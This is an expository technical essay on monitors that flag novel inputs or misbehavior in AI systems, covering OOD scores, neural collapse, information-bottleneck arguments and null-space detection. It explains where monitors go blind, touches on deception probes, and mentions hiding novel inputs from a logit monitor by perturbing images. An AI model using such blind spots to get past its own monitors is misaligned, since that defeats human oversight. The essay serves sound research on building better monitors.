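# Misbehavior monitors and the features a task model ignores

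## What a monitor reads and what a model can ignore

A misbehavior monitor raises an alarm when a running AI system's input or output looks wrong. Many monitors never examine the input directly. They read numbers the system has already computed for its own task, which takes little extra computation and often works well. Research on monitors comes from two fields. Work on image classification mostly aims to flag unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, while work on language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, more often aims to catch deception.

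A network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into six types has no way to answer "none of these", so if it receives a picture of a handwritten digit by mistake, it names a tissue type. A monitor can use the network's internal numbers to judge whether an image is unlike the training slides. A child could tell a digit from tissue, but *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) found that the monitor must flag a good share of ordinary slides to catch nearly all the digits.

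The network that does the job is the task model. While it processes an image it passes numbers from layer to layer, and these numbers are its activations. Monitors of image classifiers mostly use the activations of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. They form a vector $z$, with 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard image network. The output layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a raw score, the logit, for each:

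$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot z$$

The class with the largest logit is the answer.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the activations $z$ may encode. It often corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector $v$ for which $v \cdot z$ is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. Some properties don't have a single direction of their own. Image researchers often use "features" loosely to mean the whole vector $z$.

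This section examines the claim that a monitor which reads only the features a task model learned for its own task will miss signs of novelty or deception that were no use for that task. The claim is partly a matter of logic, since if two inputs produce identical activations, every score computed from those activations is identical too. Whether training really erases the signs a monitor needs, or leaves them somewhere a better monitor could find them, is an empirical question. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are pessimistic. They argue that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what sets an airplane apart from both, and they see no easy fix. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, are more hopeful because they found a usable sign of familiarity in a part of $z$ that doesn't affect the winning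 logit.

### Discarded, suppressed and unread features

"Ignored" can mean three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A task model discards a feature when its activations no longer encode it. For example, if a classifier's first step turns every image gray, a monitor cannot recover stain color from the later layers. The monitor needs the original image or activations from another model, or someone has to retrain the task model to keep the color.

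A feature is suppressed when the activations still encode it but it has little or no effect on the output. Suppose a penultimate layer has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the two classes have weight vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The logits are then $z_1$ and $-z_1$. If $z_2$ tracks stain color, the layer encodes the color, but changing $z_2$ doesn't change the output. A monitor that reads the logits will therefore miss the color, while one that reads the penultimate layer can detect it.

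Researchers use these words loosely. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues split $z$ into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a residual perpendicular to it, and they write that the classifier "discards" the residual. In the vocabulary above, the residual is at most suppressed, since their monitor reads it. Even "suppressed" is a little strong, because the residual can change the logits of the other classes, though not the logit of the predicted class.

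A feature is unread when the activations encode it but the monitor gives it little weight. Such a feature may still affect the output. Suppose a typical slide differs from the closest training slide by 1 unit on each of 100 activations, so its distance is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. A digit differs by the same amounts on those 100 and by 3 units on one more, where slides hardly vary. Its distance is $\sqrt{109}$, or about 10.4. The extra difference is clear on that one activation but adds little to the total distance. This monitor already reads the right layer and only needs better weights, but someone has to work out which activations to weight more heavily before the strange input arrives.

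### Four basic scores

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A low value means that the classifier is unsure which label to give, and the monitor raises an alarm.

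The energy score uses the same logits but does not divide by their total:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}$$

Low energy scores again count as suspicious, though some papers negate the score, which makes high values suspicious instead. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 3 and −2, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. The energy scores are about 10.0 and 3.0. An input that produces low logits for every class can therefore have a high softmax score and a low energy score. Both scores use only the output layer, so neither can detect a fully suppressed feature.

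The other two scores read the activations, normally those of the penultimate layer. For the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor's designer first runs the training data through the task model and records the mean activation vector $\mu_c$ of each class, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how activations usually spread around those means. The score is the distance to the closest class:

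$$s_{\text{Maha}} = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

A high score triggers the alarm. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in its direction. A deviation of 2 adds only 1 to the score where the variance is 4, but adds 400 where the variance is 0.01. The score can therefore pick up small deviations in directions where familiar inputs barely vary, and it gives less weight to large deviations in directions where they vary a lot.

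Nearest-neighbor distance makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It measures how far $z$ lies from the $k$-th closest activation vector in the training data, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here a unit of difference counts the same in every direction, which is why the digit in the example above did not stand out among a hundred ordinary discrepancies.

Designers can also apply the two distance scores to earlier layers. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one kind of visual artifact was the worst for another. The paper also distinguishes internal monitors, which use the task model's outputs or parameters, from external ones, which rely on a separate model. All four scores above are internal when computed from the task model's own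 numbers, and the claim about shared blind spots is about internal monitors.

### AUROC and FPR@95

A score needs a threshold to flag inputs, but its quality can be measured without one, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose four slides, the good cases, receive novelty scores of 1, 2, 4 and 7, and three digits, the bad cases, receive 3, 5 and 8. The digit scores higher in nine of the twelve slide–digit pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rate the strange inputs as more normal than the good ones. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

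FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures a monitor's errors at one demanding threshold, so lower is better. Researchers use the term in two ways. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of novel inputs, then count false alarms on familiar ones. Li and colleagues set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count the novel inputs that also pass.

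The two versions of FPR@95 can differ for the same monitor. Suppose it scores 20 slides and 20 digits. Catching 19 of the digits requires lowering the threshold to 30, but eight slides also score 30 or more, so the false-alarm version is 8/20, or 40%. Letting 19 of the slides pass requires a threshold just above 70, but five digits score 70 or less, so the slip-through version is 5/20, or 25%. Figures from papers that use different conventions therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

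Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a lecture on anomaly detection, calls the false-alarm version the most relevant for safety because it fixes how many dangerous cases get through and measures the false alarms that result. The tissue-slide study very likely uses it too, since it comes from the same team as *Beyond the Class Subspace* and uses the same benchmark software. If so, its figure of 26.7% for a nearest-neighbor monitor and handwritten digits means that a monitor set to catch 95% of the digits also raises a false alarm on more than one in four ordinary slides.

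### New classes and new kinds of image

The tissue classifier can meet two kinds of unfamiliar image. In-domain novelty is a new class within the familiar kind of image, such as a slide of a tissue type missing from the training data. Out-of-domain novelty is a different kind of image, such as a digit or a chest X-ray. Researchers create in-domain novelty by holding out classes. The colon dataset has nine tissue types; the classifier trains on six, and the monitor must flag the other three. The older labels "near" and "far" OOD do not match this division, because the usual near and far test sets are both out-of-domain for a classifier of tissue slides.

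Dietterich expects in-domain novelty to be harder to detect, because images from another collection differ in their overall statistics, while images of a new class come from the same camera. He also thinks it matters more in practice. His example is a project that identified freshwater insects from photographs to judge the health of streams. The classifier covered 54 classes, while the United States alone has some 1,200 species, and it was unusable until someone dealt with the other species. He remarks that a postal system that reads digits is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. Yang and colleagues disagree with this last point in *Domain Feature Collapse*, because mislabeled data can send a chest X-ray to a pathology classifier and sensors change over time.

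An experiment by Risheek Garrepalli, reported in Dietterich's lecture, roughly measures how much a monitor loses to each kind of ignoring when the novelty is in-domain. Garrepalli trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured how well various detectors could flag the other four. The largest logit, used as a score, reached an AUROC of 0.776. He then trained a random forest on the same network's penultimate activations, using labeled examples of the novel classes. No real monitor has such examples, so this classifier serves as an oracle that shows what the activations contain. It reached 0.905. The same kind of oracle reached 0.987 when the network itself had trained on all ten classes.

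The increase from 0.776 to 0.905 reflects information that was in the activations but missing from the score because it was suppressed or poorly weighted. The increase from 0.905 to 0.987 roughly reflects information that training had discarded. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones, the three figures were 0.717, 0.789 and 0.809. In both cases, more than half of the shortfall came from information still present in the activations. The split is approximate because a random forest may overlook information that another method would find, which would lead to an overestimate of the discarded share.

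Li and colleagues ran a related test with a linear oracle on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On the harder test sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from novel images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any monitor that reads those activations, though strictly this holds only for linear monitors. They also found that much of the useful information in the activations went unused. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the novel images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a feature can be present in the activations and still be of little help to someone who does not know what to look for.

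### Novelty and misbehavior

Everything so far concerns novelty, which is a relation between an input and the training data. Misbehavior is conduct by the task model that its operators would object to if they understood it, such as a deceptive answer or sabotage hidden in code. Many novel inputs lead to no misbehavior. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look slightly different, and the classifier still labels them correctly. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications people should want models to handle unfamiliar images this way, and that training a model to be unsure about them can make it worse at the job. Misbehavior can also occur without novelty, as when a language model gives a false answer to a kind of question that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

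Detecting ordinary mistakes is a different task from detecting novel inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel separately scored how well they could detect misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution inputs, although they used the same softmax probability for both.

Novelty is still some evidence of trouble, because a model that does well on familiar inputs may do badly on unfamiliar ones, but it is hard to say how much. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions and tested it on photographs with ink marks of various colors. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 with black. Across the colors, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated with the Mahalanobis monitor's success at detecting the ink ($r = 0.39$). A few ink colors are weak evidence for a general rule, but they give no reason to assume that easily detected inputs are dangerous or that hard-to-detect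 ones are harmless.

Those were also errors by an image classifier, which involve no deception. A deception monitor tries to detect a property of the model's processing, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled activations. Whether the blind-spot argument applies to such a monitor depends on what the task requires. A model can sort tissue without testing whether the image shows tissue at all. But misleading someone on purpose plausibly requires some internal record of what is true, and training tends to preserve whatever the output depends on.

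## How training on one task removes signs of novelty

Li and colleagues trained a small image network on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy on new images of those classes. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' activations almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a Mahalanobis monitor detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs.

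They argue that a classifier learns which of its known classes fits an image best, whereas a monitor has to determine whether the image belongs to any of them. Uncertainty about the best class is often a poor guide to whether an image is novel. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is rightly uncertain which label to give them, even though they are familiar. Scores based on the network's uncertainty could barely separate these photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Striped textures caused the opposite error. They belong to none of the ImageNet classes, yet the networks were as confident about them as about familiar images, and the same scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

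More training data does not help. Some monitors use a model's uncertainty about its own weights, which many researchers regard as the principled sign of novelty. Li and colleagues trained a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks on growing amounts of data and found that this method got worse at detecting novelty as the uncertainty shrank. With unlimited data the uncertainty would vanish, even though novel images would still exist. Detection improves slowly with larger models. Even with the biggest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on a vast range of photographs, their linear oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the harder test set.

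One possible fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of extra images. This improved detection of unfamiliar images on most test sets, but cut the network's accuracy on noisy or otherwise altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

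Another approach is to drop the classifier and model how likely each image is under the training data. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this can also fail. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags −2 as readily as 2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for flagging high values. Choosing the better rule requires knowing on which side the novel inputs lie, which can't be learned from familiar data alone.

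### The information bottleneck

In all these cases the network never learned what the monitor needed. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue from information theory that when all the training images are of one kind, training inevitably removes the information that distinguishes that kind from others.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a slide that is equally likely to show any of six tissue types has $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between a representation $z$ and a label $y$ is the amount by which knowing $z$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$:

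$$I(z;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z)$$

The mutual information is 2.6 bits if $z$ reveals which of the six tissue types is present, 1 bit if $z$ only narrows the six types to three, and zero if $z$ is unrelated to the type.

A representation $z$ of an image $x$ is sufficient for the label $y$ when $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$, meaning that someone who knows $z$ would learn nothing more about the label from the image. An exact copy of the image is sufficient, but it also keeps details that are irrelevant to the label. A minimal sufficient representation is one that can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it contains only what they all share. If the label is tissue type and every slide has one definite type, that type is a minimal sufficient representation.

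The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, expresses the trade-off between size and usefulness as a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

A lower loss is better. The first term adds the information $z$ retains about the image, and the second subtracts $\beta$ times the information it retains about the label. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the slides come in two equally common shades of stain that are unrelated to tissue type. A representation of the type alone has a loss of 2.6 − 5.2 = −2.6. One that also records the shade retains one more bit about the image but no more about the label, so its loss is 3.6 − 5.2 = −1.6. The bottleneck therefore favors dropping the shade.

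Ordinary classifiers minimize cross-entropy rather than this loss. Cross-entropy penalizes a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. Yang and colleagues treat ordinary training as a variation on the bottleneck, which idealizes what training achieves.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

The theorem splits each image into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which determine what kind of image it is. The two are independent, and every training image comes from the same domain.

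In the proof, the network is deterministic, so the image fixes $z$ completely and $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$. The loss then becomes $H(z) - \beta I(z;y)$. Every sufficient representation keeps all the information in the image about the label, so the second term is the same for each of them. Only $H(z)$ differs, and it cannot be smaller than $I(x;y)$.

What can such a representation depend on? If it depends on domain features alone, it is independent of the label and therefore not sufficient. If it mixes domain and class features, it has to hold all the label information plus something extra, which makes it larger than necessary. Only a representation that depends on class features alone can reach the minimum, so the best one satisfies

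$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores his color.

By the same reasoning, $z$ loses far more than the domain. If it holds only the minimum 2.6 bits needed to distinguish six tissue types, it can record the type and nothing else, so every difference between two slides of the same type disappears. A real network with 2,048 activations rarely compresses its input that far. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and use Fano's inequality for the partial case.

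### What a fraction of a bit allows

Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate for anyone who guesses one quantity from limited information about it. Let $d$ be the domain, $n$ the number of possible domains and $P_e$ the probability of a wrong guess from $z$. Then

$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(n - 1) \ge H(d) - I(d;z)$$

where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. With two equally likely domains, such as slides and digits, $H(d)$ is 1 bit and the middle term is zero, which leaves

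$$H_b(P_e) \ge 1 - I(d;z)$$

If the activations retain 0.1 bit of information about the domain, $H_b(P_e)$ must be at least 0.9, so the error rate is at least about 32%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The minimum falls to 11% with 0.5 bit and to 1.3% with 0.9 bit. Any monitor will therefore often misidentify the domain if the activations retain only a little information about it.

Fano's inequality can also be used in reverse, to show from a monitor's success that some information survived. The nearest-neighbor monitor on colon slides missed 5% of the digits when it raised false alarms on 26.7% of the slides, so it would misclassify about 15.9% of an equal mix of the two. Its activations therefore held at least 0.37 bit about the domain, out of a possible 1, whereas strict collapse would have left none.

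A monitor's failure proves much less, because a high error rate can mean either that there is little information or that the score uses plenty of information badly. Yang and colleagues say that they do not measure mutual information directly and that their results only give a lower bound on it. That bound can be loose. In their data, the average FPR@95 for out-of-domain images on the same colon network was 53.0% with the maximum softmax probability and 12.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. Most of the softmax monitor's errors can't be due to missing information, because a different score on the same activations avoided them.

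### Training images and foreign images

A deeper difficulty is that mutual information depends on the inputs it is computed over. The theorem concerns the training images, but a monitor has to handle inputs from outside them.

A network's activations could record the tissue type and one extra number, which is 0 for anything with the colors of a stained slide and 1 for anything else. This number is always 0 on the training slides, and a constant has no entropy, so it adds nothing to $H(z)$ and the network has the same bottleneck loss as one without it. The network also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because its activations carry no information about domain features over the training slides. Yet a monitor that read the extra number would catch every black-and-white digit.

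So the bottleneck loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping such a signal. The step from the theorem to Fano's inequality doesn't account for this. The training slides all come from one domain, so the representation carries zero information about the domain during training. The Fano calculation assumes an even mix of slides and digits, and on that mix the same representation could still carry a full bit.

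Weight decay is a better reason to expect removal. It is a standard part of training that penalizes large weights, whether or not any training image uses them. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues analyze a simple linear network, $z = Ax$, with two classes. Each image is $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving accuracy, so the best $A$ ignores those directions. If a foreign image differs from a familiar one only in those directions, both produce the same activations. Weight decay would remove the extra number in the example above for the same reason.

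The effect is less clean in deep networks, because a filter that responds to the edge of a cell also responds to the edge of a digit, and weight decay cannot remove one response without the other. How much of the signs of novelty survives training therefore has to be measured.

### Class subspaces and neural collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* therefore looks at the geometry of the activations. The covariance of the training activations splits into two parts:

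$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\text{between classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid y=c\big]}_{\text{within classes}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is the mean activation vector of that class, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The between-class part describes how far apart the class means lie, and the within-class part describes how images scatter around their own class mean. Two points lie on a line and three on a plane, so the differences between the means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ directions. For six tissue types, that is at most five of the 2,048 directions. If the within-class part shrinks to zero, all the variation in the training data lies in this class subspace.

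Something close to this happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues described the pattern in 2020 and named it neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) describes it formally. The within-class covariance goes to zero, so all images of a class end up with the same activation vector. The class means end up equally far from their common center and separated by equal angles, about 102° for six classes. Each class's output weight vector $w_c$ ends up pointing in the same direction as the class's mean, and the largest logit belongs to the class with the nearest mean. A fully collapsed network has one activation vector per class, which is also the minimal sufficient representation in the bottleneck argument.

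To see how far real networks go, Yang and colleagues computed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a meaningful share of the variance. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \ln \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is 5 when variance is spread evenly over five directions, and 1.4 when 90% of it lies in one direction and 10% in another. Effective rank was measured in ResNet-50 networks trained first on ImageNet and then on one of eight narrower datasets.

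| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share of variance | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 46,650 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 50,250 |
| Fashion products | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 31,500 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 14,625 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 108,060 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 2,307 |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 2,310 |
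| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 1,245 |

In all of the eight networks except garbage and rocks, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which Yang and colleagues count as severe collapse. The yoga network is unusual because its activations use only a few directions but still vary a good deal within each class.

Yang and colleagues attribute the exceptions to visual variety, arguing that images within a class differ too much for the network to compress them without losing the information needed to classify them. The rock collection does include close-ups, outdoor rock formations and a marble countertop. But the three datasets with the most within-class variance are also the three smallest. Every network trained for 300 passes over its data in batches of 256, so the colon tissue network received about 55,000 weight updates and the rock network only about 1,500. The rock network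 may have stopped training long before it could collapse. Training all eight networks for the same number of updates would help separate the two explanations.

The best evidence that training itself causes the loss comes from networks that start out with rich features. As Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on a single-domain dataset, its effective rank fell and false alarms for novel inputs generally rose. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a nearest-neighbor monitor's average FPR@95 for out-of-domain images rose from 0.9% with the original DINOv2 to 25.4% after such training. The architecture, starting weights and type of score were the same, so the difference must come from the further training.

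### The distance-failure theorem

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem on why distance scores fail in a collapsed network. It splits each activation vector into a part inside the class subspace and a part $z_\perp$ outside it. Suppose that the outside part is small for familiar and novel inputs alike, with an average squared length, or energy, of at most $\tau^2$. Suppose also that inside the subspace novel inputs differ from familiar ones by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The theorem then limits how far apart the nearest-neighbor scores of the two groups can be:

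$$W_1\big(s_{\text{kNN}}(z_{\text{familiar}}),\, s_{\text{kNN}}(z_{\text{novel}})\big) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2, \qquad L_k \le 1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. $L_k$ limits how much the score can change when an activation vector moves by one unit.

The proof uses the Pythagorean theorem. The squared distance between two activation vectors is the sum of their squared distances inside and outside the subspace. The outside part averages at most $4\tau^2$, so leaving it out changes little, and the inside part differs by at most $\varepsilon$.

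The theorem contains a mistake, because the nearest-neighbor score is a distance, not a squared distance. Suppose every familiar input sits exactly on its class mean, and every novel input differs from a class mean only by a distance of 0.1 outside the subspace. Then $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so the theorem limits the gap between the scores to 0.04. But the familiar inputs score 0 and the novel ones score 0.1. The bound is easy to correct. It would grow with $\tau$ instead of $\tau^2$, and would still be small when $\tau$ is small.

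The example also points to a problem that a corrected bound would not solve. Scores of 0 and 0.1 are close together, but they never overlap, so the monitor's AUROC is 1. A monitor only needs novel inputs to score higher than familiar ones, by any margin. In a fully collapsed network, familiar inputs have no component outside the class subspace, so even a tiny outside component would identify an input as novel. Distance scores fail only if a novel input's outside component is small compared with the ordinary scatter of familiar inputs, and the theorem does not establish that it is.

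The argument about the Mahalanobis distance has a similar gap. In practice, designers add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues point out that this limits how much the score can amplify a faint signal, but the limit is $1/\lambda$, which is large when $\lambda$ is small. An outside energy of 0.01 contributes at most 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 1, but as much as 100 when $\lambda$ is 0.0001. Yang and colleagues present their bounds as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that no score could recover the signal.

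They also measured the outside energy directly in 40 networks, covering five choices of held-out classes for each of the eight datasets. In 38 of the networks, novel inputs had more energy outside the class subspace on average than familiar ones. Both exceptions were among the severely collapsed datasets. A difference in averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, so it can't be used to judge how well a monitor would work. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training erases the signal entirely.

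### Where novel inputs land

Liu and Qin suggest that some signs of novelty survive because training moves the activation vectors of familiar images away from the origin and toward their class's weight vector, but doesn't move those of novel images this way. Novel images should therefore have shorter activation vectors that align less closely with any class's weight vector. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, a monitor that combined these two signs reached an AUROC of 0.944 by the 50th pass over the training data, compared with 0.913 for the maximum softmax probability.

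Shorter activation vectors tend to produce smaller logits and less confident predictions. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a consistent pattern. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward a constant, roughly the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For six equally common tissue types, that guess gives each type a probability of one in six, and a softmax monitor would flag it. But if 90% of the training slides showed the same type, the guess would give that type a probability of 90%, and the monitor would not flag it.

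In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) asked whether novel inputs leave the class subspace altogether. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angle between each class mean and the mean activation vector of novel images. As training went on, the novel mean became closer to perpendicular to the class means. This result is about averages, so individual novel images may still lie close to a class.

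In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted activations from a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure. The novel images lay almost entirely in the same subspace as the familiar ones, even though the network had hundreds of spare dimensions. They moved into the spare dimensions only after Wu and colleagues added a loss that penalized any alignment between the outlier training images and the class weight vectors. The plot covers two classes and one set of novel images, so it shows that novel inputs can stay inside the subspace but not how often they do.

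There is also evidence that collapse helps detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers were better for detecting novel images ($R = 0.77$) but worse for learning new classes ($R = -0.60$). Researchers also disagree about what a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues found. Harun and colleagues and Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse improves detection, while Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, cite it as evidence that collapse harms detection.

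Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. ImageNet mixes animals, vehicles and household objects, so the features that reveal what kind of image it is also help separate the classes, and training favors keeping them. Training on colon slides doesn't favor keeping such features, because they don't help separate the classes there. The correlation was also measured across layers of a single network, and deeper layers differ from earlier ones in other ways besides their degree of collapse.

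The two effects can also coexist. Collapse weakens the trace that a novel input leaves, but it also packs familiar inputs into tight clusters, which makes a weak trace easier to see. In the colon network, within-class scatter is less than 1% of the variance, so even a faint component outside the class subspace could stand out if the monitor reads that part of the activations.

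## Signals the network keeps but its output layer suppresses

A common monitor for image classifiers raises an alarm when the largest logit is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that this monitor mainly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a network has features for fur, ears and a snout, all with positive weights for the class "dog". A photograph of a dog activates all three and produces a high logit. A photograph of a bottle activates few features of any known class, so all its logits are low and the monitor flags it, even if the network has no feature for glass or screw caps.

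A logit stays high as long as the familiar features are there, whatever else the image contains, so Dietterich and Guyer predict that the monitor will miss an unknown object next to a familiar one. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately. They also expect that an attacker could hide a novel object by altering the image slightly to raise one logit. False alarms should occur when something covers part of a familiar object, since this removes familiar features.

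### Blurring the familiar object

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes produced about 10 activations above 1 on average, compared with about 6 for images of the other four classes.

To find out whether the missing features described the object or its background, Dietterich and Guyer trained another classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven, including cats, cars and sofas. They then blurred the object in each photograph of a familiar class and left the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. Some features became less active when the object was blurred, and others became more active. They divided each group by whether the feature's weight was positive or negative, which gave four types.

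For each of 857 novel photographs, the researchers calculated how much each type of feature lowered the largest logit. Nearly all the variation between photographs came from features that respond to a familiar object and have a positive weight. In the photograph with the lowest logit, these features accounted for a drop of 6.2, and the other three types together for about 1.3. In the photographs with the highest logits, the same features were more active than in a typical familiar image, so the novel objects passed as familiar.

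The four types leave out features that Dietterich and Guyer counted as neutral. They sorted features by the effect of blurring familiar photographs, and blurring a dog doesn't change a feature that no dog activates. A feature that only a novel object activates would usually count as neutral too, but it could still lower the logit through a negative weight. The experiment shows that the absence of familiar features matters a great deal, but it can't rule out a contribution from new ones.

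The blurred photographs confirmed the prediction about false alarms. The largest logit separated sharp photographs of familiar objects from photographs of novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671, which fell to 0.540 when the familiar objects were blurry. Dietterich and Guyer did not test a novel object beside a familiar one, because they had removed multi-object photographs from the dataset.

They also predicted that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which weights each activation the same way for every class and so counts many that are irrelevant to the predicted class. With six known CIFAR-10 classes and four novel ones, the AUROC was 0.883 for the largest logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the colon slides, however, the Mahalanobis distance did far better than the maximum softmax probability. The novel images in that test were of a different kind altogether,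 while the held-out CIFAR-10 classes are in-domain. Using more of the activations can therefore improve detection of one kind of novelty and worsen detection of another.

### The null space of the output layer

Suppose a layer has two activations, and one class has the weight vector $(2, 0)$. A known input produces the activations $(4, 0.1)$ and a novel input produces $(4, 6)$. Both get a logit of $2 \times 4 = 8$. If the other classes also give the second activation a weight of zero, the two inputs have the same logits, and therefore the same softmax and energy scores, and only the second activation distinguishes them.

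Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed reading such directions directly. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors. Its null space contains every vector $n$ for which $Wn = 0$, and adding any multiple of $n$ to the activations leaves the logits unchanged:

$$W(z + \lambda n) = Wz + \lambda Wn = Wz$$

In the example, the null space is the direction $(0, 1)$. A network with 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 such directions, and one with six classes has at least 2,042. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls these directions "insignificant", although activations along them still carry information about the input and help detect novel images.

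The null-space score is the share of the activation vector's length that lies outside the null space:

$$s_{\text{null}} = \frac{\lVert P_W z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Here $P_W z$ is the part of $z$ in the span of the class weight vectors. A low score triggers the alarm. The known input scores $4/\sqrt{16.01}$, or almost 1, and the novel input scores $4/\sqrt{52}$, or 0.55.

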